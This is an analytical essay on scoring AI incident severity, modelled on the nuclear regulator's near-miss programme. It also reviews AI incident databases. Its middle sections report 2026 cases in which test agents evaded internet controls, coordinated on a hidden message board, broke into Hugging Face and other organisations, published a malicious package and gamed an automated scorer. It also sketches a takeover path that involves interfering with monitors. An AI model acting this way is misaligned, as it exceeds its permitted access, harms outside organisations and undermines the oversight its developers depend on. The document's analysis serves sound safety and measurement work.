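The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives each near miss a probability instead of classing it as severe or routine. Analysts estimate how close each event came to core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. The NRC set up this programme, called Accident Sequence Precursor, in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

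The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how the agency identifies accident precursors. Plant operators must report certain events. A contractor reviews 100 to 200 of these reports in full each year and screens out about 85% of reports as unimportant. For the rest, NRC analysts adjust a computer model of the plant to match what happened, then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. A second analyst checks every evaluation, and the operator has 30 days to comment if the event qualifies as a precursor.

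The calculation uses an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail. Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. The storm has happened, so it gets a probability of 1. Core damage would also require the emergency generators to fail (1 in 100), a backup pump to fail (1 in 20) and the operators to restore power too late (1 in 5). The conditional probability of core damage is

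0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0001

If one generator had been out for repair, the chance of having no generator might have been 1 in 10, which would raise the result to 0.001. No harm occurs in either case.

| Probability of core damage | The NRC's term |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor |

When equipment is broken for weeks but no emergency happens, the analysts calculate how much the probability of core damage rose during that time and apply the same thresholds. For some reactor shutdowns, the threshold for a precursor is higher than one in a million, which excludes uncomplicated ones.

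Significant precursors are rare. The NRC documented 138 precursors in one decade, but the most recent significant one dates from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was found to have a badly damaged reactor vessel head and other faults. It scored 0.006. The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama scored much higher. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that in 1982 the NRC estimated a 39% chance of core damage from another fire that disabled as much equipment. The 1975 fire did not damage the core, so a record of realised harm would list it only as an expensive fire.

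### Adding up the scores

Scores can be added, which grades cannot. Suppose a year has ten events with a probability of 0.001 each and one with a probability of 0.02. The expected number of accidents is

10 × 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.03

Two thirds of the total comes from one event. An analyst who simply counted near misses would give that event a weight of one in eleven, and could report an improvement the next year if the number of small near misses fell from ten to five. The total also depends heavily on that event's score. If the correct score were a third as large or three times as large, the total would be 0.017 or 0.07.

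The real scores are less lopsided. The NRC's list has seven significant precursors from June 1985 to 2002, and their scores add up to 0.031. About a third of that comes from one event, a loss of cooling water at Davis-Besse in 1985.

A near miss that has a score can also count as a fraction of a severe incident in a linked model. In the earlier example, power companies had no severe break-ins in two years, and borrowing from similar categories gave an estimate of 0.67 a year. If agents had made one attempt with a 20% chance of success, the analyst could enter 0.2 incidents instead of zero, and the estimate would rise to 0.73.

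This works only if the analyst treats accidents the same way as near misses. Suppose five events each had a 20% chance of becoming a disaster. On average, one will. Counting that one as a full disaster and the other four as 0.2 each gives 1.8, although the expected number was 1. To avoid the error, the analyst can score all five at 0.2, including the one that went wrong, or count only the disaster. The NRC keeps Three Mile Island off its list of precursors because the core was damaged, so someone who added that accident to the scores would be mixing the two methods.

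Regulators can also use the scores to set targets. The NRC (1999) aimed for no more than one significant precursor a year, and it later lowered the target to zero. The agency could then miss a safety target in a year with no accidents.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later added that agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

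The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), the monitor's entry on the case, rates the breach as an "AI incident" because it directly harmed property. The entry does not rate it as a hazard or a serious incident. The rating seems fair for the harm done, but it doesn't show how much worse the attack could have been.

One could defend almost any grade on the CSET scale. Limited damage to property is "minor", while near-disruption on a global scale is "critical". Many people rely on files that Hugging Face hosts, and the agents had administrator-level access to several of its clusters, which might have let them alter those files. Whether they came close to doing so depends on whether closeness is judged by access or by motive. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that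 the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Their access may have put them one step from a far worse event, but they were much further from it in motive, because altering public models would not have helped them.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models broke into three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the machines. In the case with the most serious impact, a model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's live data.

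In another case, a model published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, before the registry's security systems removed it. At that rate, a package that stayed up for a week would have run on about 2,500 systems. But automated scanners were among the first to install it, so the early rate may be a poor guide. Nobody knows how long the package would have stayed up if the automatic removal had failed, either. The estimate of potential harm could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

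Both cases would qualify for the AIID, but that would not settle whether they belong with the severe incidents.

### One event or seven hundred

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which happened over one weekend. If an editor gave each of those agents its own entry, the AIID would grow by more than 40%.

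The other cases raise the same counting problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, which could count as 10 events or 19. The OECD's monitor has a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), for the three organisations in Anthropic's case.

| Case | Lowest count | Other possible counts |
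|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 1 attack | About 700 agents, or more than 17,000 recorded actions |
| Anthropic's disclosure | 1 database entry | 3 organisations, or 6 test runs |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | 10 runs | 19 actions |

How to count an incident depends on the question. In an estimate of how often this kind of failure happens, the Hugging Face break-in should count once, because the agents shared tools and instructions, and most joined because others had. The Federal Reserve's rule for banks gives the same answer, since it treats losses with a common trigger as one event. The number of agents then describes the size of the event.

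The NRC has a similar rule for overlapping failures. If one emergency generator is out of order for a month and the other is under repair for five days of that month, analysts examine those five days as one combined event, because the plant had no working emergency generator and scoring the two faults separately would miss that danger. The agents are comparable, since Wijk and colleagues believe that together they reached milestones that similar agents working alone probably could not have.

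To estimate how reliably a safeguard works, an analyst needs to count individual runs as well as incidents. One possible safeguard is that a model stops on its own when it recognises that it is attacking a real company. In Anthropic's cases, this happened in one of three incidents (33%) but only one of six runs (17%), because four runs led to the same organisation and the model continued in all four. The safeguard's apparent success rate therefore depends on the unit, though Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of so few cases.

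The Hugging Face case seems to offer far more data. Of 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. But they were not 533 independent tests. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions is ρ, then n agents carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 533 agents are worth about ten. They also represent only the agents that had found the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands in the same set of tests, so the 700 attackers were more than half of those on the board but at most a few per cent of the total.

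### Scoring without a tested event tree

Nuclear analysts can score a near miss because engineers know how a reactor works, have a model of each plant and have records of how often pumps and generators fail. Nobody has a tested event tree for AI agents, so the steps from a break-in to a catastrophe, and their probabilities, are partly guesswork. According to this objection, scores for potential severity are opinions, and a database that graded incidents by them would record its editors' worries about what could have happened.

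An assessment by Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, shows how much judgement is involved. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating by AI models known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure describes a distance, not a probability, and an event can be halfway to a disaster and still have had almost no chance of getting there. One reader listed possible mechanisms for a takeover, from robots to biological weapons, and doubted that most would be available within six months.

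Cotra's explanation of her view is close to an event tree without probabilities. Agents would set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, interfere with the systems that monitor it, draw in newer models and gain control as the company handed them more of its work. Governments that had come to depend on the same systems would then be exposed. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance, given the steps before it, the whole path has a probability of about 3%. If each has a 10% chance, the probability is 1 in 100,000. Two people who differ moderately about every step can therefore reach overall estimates that differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

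Mengesha and colleagues say an analyst should decline to give an estimate when the experts' plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, or when the experts cannot agree. They wrote this rule for estimates of harm and exposure, but by the same standard nobody should score the July break-in for its chance of leading to an AI takeover.

Nearer outcomes are easier to score. Suppose two raters estimate the chance that the July agents could have kept a hidden copy of themselves running for a month.

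| Step | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| The agents try to do it | 50% | 1% |
| They find computers to run on | 50% | 50% |
| Nobody notices for a month | 20% | 20% |
| All three | 5% | 0.1% |

The raters' figures differ by a factor of 50, entirely because of the first step. Without the breakdown, the raters might have argued about computer security, on which they agree. Researchers can investigate the first step. The finding that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer favours the lower figure, since the agents showed little interest in hiding from people. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have hidden from people if they had focused on them instead of the scorer.

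A step can sometimes be measured. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. With the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the rate of compromise could fall by a factor of more than 100. An analyst could use such a result for one branch of a tree, though it comes from the company whose models caused the incident. The result also means that the same agents deserve two quite different scores, one for the test as OpenAI ran it and one for a product with its normal safeguards.

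Several raters who agree can still all be wrong, particularly if they have read the same news reports. Nuclear engineers have a partial check, because the NRC compares the precursors that occur with the accidents that are most likely under its risk models. AI researchers could start doing the same by writing down the paths they expect accidents to take now and recording which steps later incidents complete. Until then, potential severity is most useful as a separate database field, with a range and the raters' names, next to a grade for the harm that happened. Analysts who distrust the potential severity ratings can then ignore them, which they could not do with a single combined grade.

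Who rates an incident matters because developers now describe the potential severity of their own incidents. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for the world. Anthropic described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. Both descriptions may be accurate, but no outside analyst scored the two companies' incidents on the same scale.

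### When a near miss looks like a success

Better scores may not make people more careful. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations learn from obvious failures but struggle to learn from near misses, because managers see them as successes and feel safer. In one of their experiments, two groups received information about failures, and one also received information about near misses. That group judged the risk more acceptable.

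A near miss can justify some reassurance if it ended well because a safeguard worked, since that is evidence that the safeguard is effective. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) therefore limits the term to good outcomes that depended on chance and excludes last-minute rescues. The malicious package in Anthropic's case doesn't fit this definition well, because the registry's security systems removed it as they should. An event tree can handle both lucky outcomes and successful safeguards, because a safeguard that worked once still has a chance of failing.

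Tinsley and colleagues also found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The wording of a database entry could therefore influence its readers. For example, an entry could describe the same break-in as "Limited internal data accessed, no customers affected" or as "agents gained administrator-level access to several clusters".

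OpenAI also had an early warning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board. The tests resumed, the agents set up a new board by 8 July, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or what it meant, so this is not a clear case of people feeling safer after a near miss.

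METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, now wants AI companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Under that system, someone would have had to decide in May whether an agent's message to other agents was serious. The message had caused no reported harm, so it would probably have ranked near the bottom of a log ordered by actual harm.

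## What present AI incident data can support

Outsiders learned about the agents' message board of May 2026 from accounts of the much worse break-in that followed in July. Most minor incidents are not followed by a worse one and never become public. Severe incidents are harder to keep quiet, so they make up a larger share of the public record than of all incidents.

### How selective reporting distorts severity

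Suppose people report 1% of minor incidents, 10% of moderate ones and 90% of severe ones.

| Severity | True number | Share reported | Number on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Severe | 10 | 90% | 9 |

For every severe incident, 10,000 minor and 100 moderate ones occur, but the recorded ratio is about 111 minor to 11 moderate to 1 severe.

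Suppose each level is ten times as harmful as the one below. The true numbers fall by a factor of 100 at each step, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 2. The recorded numbers fall by a factor of about ten, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Extending the recorded pattern would give 0.9 incidents one level above severe and 0.09 two levels above, while the true pattern gives 0.1 and 0.001.

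More generally, if the chance that someone reports an incident grows in proportion to x^b, where x is its severity, a true tail exponent of a appears in the record as a − b. In the example, b is about 1. The chance of reporting can't exceed 100%, so above the severity at which people report nearly everything, the record has the true exponent again. Fitting a threshold model only to incidents above that severity would avoid the distortion, but here there are only nine.

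Changes in reporting also affect trends. If people started reporting 2% of minor incidents instead of 1%, the recorded total would rise from 1,109 to 2,109, an increase of 90%, even if nothing had become more dangerous. Better reporting could raise the severe count only from nine to ten. This is a good reason to track severe incidents separately, although a count of nine varies a lot by chance.

An analyst who knew the reporting rates could correct the distortion by dividing each recorded number by its rate. The result would be very sensitive to the rate for minor incidents. The 1,000 recorded incidents would represent 100,000 actual incidents at a rate of 1%, but 200,000 at 0.5% and 50,000 at 2%.

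More severe harm isn't always better reported. Paeth and colleagues point out that some harm is spread over thousands of people and may not be visible in any one of them. Their example is an allegation that YouTube's recommendations showed more content about election fraud to the users who most doubted the election result. Such harm could be large without any individual having a reason to report it.

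### Self-driving cars in two records

For most AI systems, nobody knows what share of incidents becomes public. Self-driving cars are an exception because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total miles every year.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 793 of these mandatory reports with 75 self-driving incidents in the AIID from July 2014 to February 2025. The monthly counts in the two records had a correlation of only 0.123, so each explained about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing two months for news to appear raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

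The team also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", by its number of incidents and whether that number was rising. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

The difference matters most for judging whether an intervention worked. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its operations. Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month, and after the suspension it reported almost none. Self-driving incidents in the AIID, however, rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to media coverage. A regulator who relied on the AIID could have concluded that the suspension achieved nothing.

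They tested 17 events this way, including fatal crashes and new rules. None had a significant effect on the AIID series, and eight moved it in the opposite direction to the one expected.

Some of the mismatch comes from comparing different things. The AIID includes incidents outside California, Tesla cars with a human driver supervising, and a few entries that were not collisions. It also had no self-driving incidents in 57% of months and never more than four in any month. Even a random sample that small would follow the collision reports only loosely.

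### A severity trend that two crashes would reverse

Abraham and colleagues also weighted the 75 incidents by severity.

| Grade | Weight | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 |

The monthly incident count and the monthly total of incident weights had a correlation of 0.47. Abraham and colleagues report that the count was flat, with a rise of 0.006 incidents a month that could easily be chance (p = 0.775). The weighted total rose by 0.011 a month, which was close to significant (p = 0.078). They suggest that incidents may be becoming more serious while their number stays stable.

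But the p-value of 0.775 doesn't fit the paper's other figures. With 128 months of data and the reported variance of 0.75, a rise of 0.006 a month should have a p-value below 0.01. A second model in the paper, fitted to the same incidents, implies almost the same rise and gives p = 0.007, so the number of recorded incidents probably did increase. Relative to their averages, the count rose by about 1% a month and the weighted total by about 0.8%, so there is no sign that the typical incident became more serious.

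A bigger problem, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, is that the grades measure national-security impact. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *NatSec Impact Framework* grades an incident by its effect on the country it mainly targets, and a crash that kills one pedestrian has little effect on national security. This is why 96% of the incidents are graded negligible or minor and none severe, even though the data include a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016 and a fatal Uber crash in March 2018. Of the three incidents graded substantial, only Cruise's was a crash. One of the others implicated the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and the other involved allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

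Giving those two fatal crashes the weight of 50 meant for severe incidents would turn the rise of 0.011 a month into a fall of about 0.006, because both happened in the first half of the period. Changing two of the 75 grades can reverse the trend, so neither trend is strong evidence about safety.

### Rates without a good measure of exposure

Abraham and colleagues used the mileage reports to calculate an incident rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the AIID recorded 39 self-driving incidents and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell over the period, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). Abraham and colleagues conclude that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the number of incidents. This is plausible, but the incidents came from several places, while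 the miles came only from California. Dividing the mandatory collision reports by the miles would avoid this mismatch.

Deepfakes have no measure of use equivalent to miles, so the team counted how many users had starred eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They halved the value of each star every two years to allow for tools going out of date. From February to September 2025, the AIID gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the study. That rate was close to the long-run average relative to the weighted stars and after adjusting for media attention.

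Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk returned to normal or the number of stars grew faster than the number of incidents. Stars measure programmers' interest in the code, while the risk depends on how many deepfakes people make and what they use them for. A criminal gang that sends a million fake videos made with one program may never star it.

### News coverage as a stand-in for harm

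A larger database doesn't solve these problems if it records the wrong quantity. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) collected 264,776 news reports of AI incidents, mostly from English and Chinese sources, and grouped them into 54,386 clusters, one per incident. The number of reports per incident approximately follows a power law with an exponent of 2.53.

This distribution describes media attention, so it doesn't give AI researchers the severity distribution they lack. An embarrassing chatbot reply can attract more coverage than a theft whose victim wants to keep it quiet. If 2.53 is the density exponent, as is usual for such fits, the tail exponent is 1.53, and incidents with ten times as many reports are about 34 times rarer. To estimate the chance of a billion-dollar loss from this exponent, researchers would first have to show how coverage increases with harm.

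Even as a measure of attention, the tail depends on how the software groups the reports. Zhang and colleagues first tried a rule that put two reports in the same cluster if a chain of matching reports connected them. This produced a cluster of more than 260,000 reports, nearly the whole collection. They then required every report in a cluster to match every other one, and the largest cluster then had 151 reports.

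That maximum may also be partly artificial. For each report, the software looked for matches only among the 150 reports with the most similar text and the 150 with the most similar event details. The largest cluster has 151 reports, one more than the search limit, which suggests that the limit may have left some reports out of the clusters for widely covered stories.

The stricter rule also splits some incidents. In a test on 351 known incidents, the software produced 476 clusters. If it split incidents equally often in the full collection, the 54,386 clusters would represent about 40,000 incidents.

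RiskNet's labels can't replace a measure of harm. Each incident has a risk level based on the EU's AI Act, which classifies systems by how they are used rather than by how much damage an incident did. In testing, the model that assigned these levels chose the correct level out of four about 54% of the time.

### Concentration in the MIT data

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) report how concentrated ten types of AI harm are, but they use "concentration" in a sense that does not test for heavy tails.

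The data are 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. For each type of harm, an incident has separate severity grades for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. Economists use the Lorenz curve and the related Gini index to measure income inequality. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once, here the three kinds of grade.

Giudici and colleagues apply the method to the number of incidents at each of the five severity levels. With only one kind of grade, the index would be

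G = Σ |cᵢ − cⱼ| / (2 × 5² × c̄)

where cᵢ is the number of incidents at level i, c̄ is the average number per level, and the sum covers every ordered pair of levels. If 100 incidents are all negligible, G is 0.8. If all 100 are catastrophic, G is also 0.8, because the formula ignores which level the incidents are at. It is zero if each level has 20.

Environmental harm has the highest score in the study, 0.461. If every incident had the lowest grade for all three kinds of harm, the score would be 0.462. Environmental harm ranks first because almost no incident caused any. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Severity* page, only one incident has a grade above negligible for direct environmental damage.

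The paper also includes a simpler measure that accounts for the order of the levels. For direct harm, this measure ranks malicious content first and environmental harm last. The two rankings are exact opposites except for one neighbouring pair.

Giudici and colleagues warn that a high concentration score doesn't by itself mean greater severity, but they suggest it may help identify which types of harm deserve closer examination. With these data, a regulator who followed the ranking would start with the type of harm that AI incidents are least often known to cause.

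### Grades assigned by language models

*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Incident Tracker, 2026) describes a pilot study of how well language models assign the MIT grades. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently graded ten incidents, then agreed on a final grade for each rating. The study compared eight models' grades with the reviewers' final grades.

Several models matched or beat the agreement between the two reviewers, but that agreement was low. The reviewers scored only 0.31 for severity of harm, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison also favoured the models because they were compared with grades the reviewers had discussed, which should contain fewer individual mistakes and so be easier to agree with than one person's first answer.

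Mylius estimated from earlier spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity grade one or two points off from what a person would give. The pilot report adds that models can bunch their grades in a narrow part of the scale, which would hide the extreme incidents that matter most for estimating the tail.

Even a low error rate can distort a count of severe incidents. Suppose 20 of 1,000 incidents are severe, and a model used to grade severity misses four of them. If it also grades 3% of the other 980 as severe, it adds about 29 false ones. The record then lists 45 severe incidents, nearly two thirds of them misgraded.

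When a chart uses each incident's highest grade in any category, the error rate per incident can easily reach 3%. If each incident has ten independent grades, this takes only a 0.3% chance of wrongly grading each one as severe.

Reviewers could remove the false positives by reading all 45 incidents. Finding the four missed incidents would take more work, because they are scattered among the other 955. Reviewers could start with incidents one level below the cut-off, since most grading errors are probably small.

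A new model can also create a false trend if it grades more harshly than the old one. The MIT team plans to regrade all incidents when it changes models, which avoids this problem. Analysts who saved the old grades should not combine them with the new ones.

### What analysts can do with these records now

The records are better suited to studying incidents individually than to fitting distributions.

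| Analysis | What present data allow | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed study of a severe incident | Possible where a developer or investigator has published an account | News reports rarely explain the cause |
| Spotting new kinds of incident | Possible | Some harms never reach the news |
| Trend in severe incidents | A rough estimate, once people have checked the grades | Few incidents, so wide margins of error |
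| Incidents per use | Mainly self-driving cars in California | Little exposure data for other systems |
| Linked model | A demonstration of how the answer changes with the amount borrowed | Little evidence on how similar the groups are |
| One severity distribution for all incidents | None that would be reliable | Selective reporting, and grades instead of amounts |

Abraham and colleagues learned more from the self-driving incidents by reading them than by fitting models to the counts. They left out the Tesla cars and looked for signs that companies had started or stopped operating. They found three dates: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, an incident in June 2022 that signalled Cruise's arrival, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. The last two marked the start and end of a period of higher risk in the mandatory data. They had already analysed those data, so this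 wasn't a blind test of what experts could learn from the AIID alone.

A threshold model of large financial losses is probably the most promising statistical project. News reports often give the amount stolen, and big thefts are more likely to become public than small ones. But in the data that Giudici and colleagues used, only ten incidents had the top grade for direct financial harm. Ten losses would leave the tail exponent very uncertain, so analysts would need to lower the threshold or add thefts from other sources. They would also have to separate AI-assisted fraud from break-ins by agents, because the two may have different tails.

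None of the records can support an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Any estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail of the severity distribution or on judgements about how a catastrophe might happen.

### The fields a record needs

Five additions would make more of these analyses possible.

| Field | What to record | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How much people use each kind of system, including uses that cause no harm | Rates instead of counts |
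| Realised severity | Deaths, dollars lost or people affected, with a range | Severity distributions and threshold models |
| Potential severity | The plausible worst outcome, its estimated probability and who estimated it | Analysis of near misses |
| Causal path | The steps that led to the harm and the safeguards that failed or worked | Comparison of minor and severe incidents with similar causes |
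| Reporting route | News, mandatory report, company disclosure or public submission, with the dates of the event and the report | Estimates of how many incidents are missing |

Mandatory reporting would help most with the distortion in the first example. Suppose companies must report every incident of a certain kind to a regulator, which receives reports of 50 severe incidents and 1,000 minor ones. If 45 of the severe incidents and 10 of the minor ones also appear in the news, the coverage rates are 90% and 1%. Analysts could use those rates to correct news-based counts in places without mandatory reporting, if journalists there choose stories in much the same way.

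Recording each incident's reporting route would also keep new laws from creating false trends. Mandatory reports under the EU's AI Act could sharply raise the number of known incidents in their first year. With the route recorded, analysts could track news-based and mandatory reports separately. They would also need a shared identifier for each incident, since several countries may handle the same one separately. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, note that there are no working criteria for when an incident should be escalated beyond the national level.

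Accounts of what caused an incident will have gaps even if companies cooperate. Paeth and colleagues point out that a company may not have kept the relevant logs, or that someone may have destroyed them. One classification scheme in the AIID already handles such gaps by marking each technical cause as known or possible and quoting the passage that supports it. The scheme covered 188 incidents when they wrote. Editors could record severity the same way, so that an unknown loss isn't recorded as zero.

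Editors can't fill in the exposure field from news reports, because the news doesn't cover the millions of tasks that agents complete without incident. The companies that run the systems have to supply those figures. California's annual mileage reports are a good model. For AI agents, companies could report how many tasks their agents ran each month with internet access, even for months when nothing went wrong.
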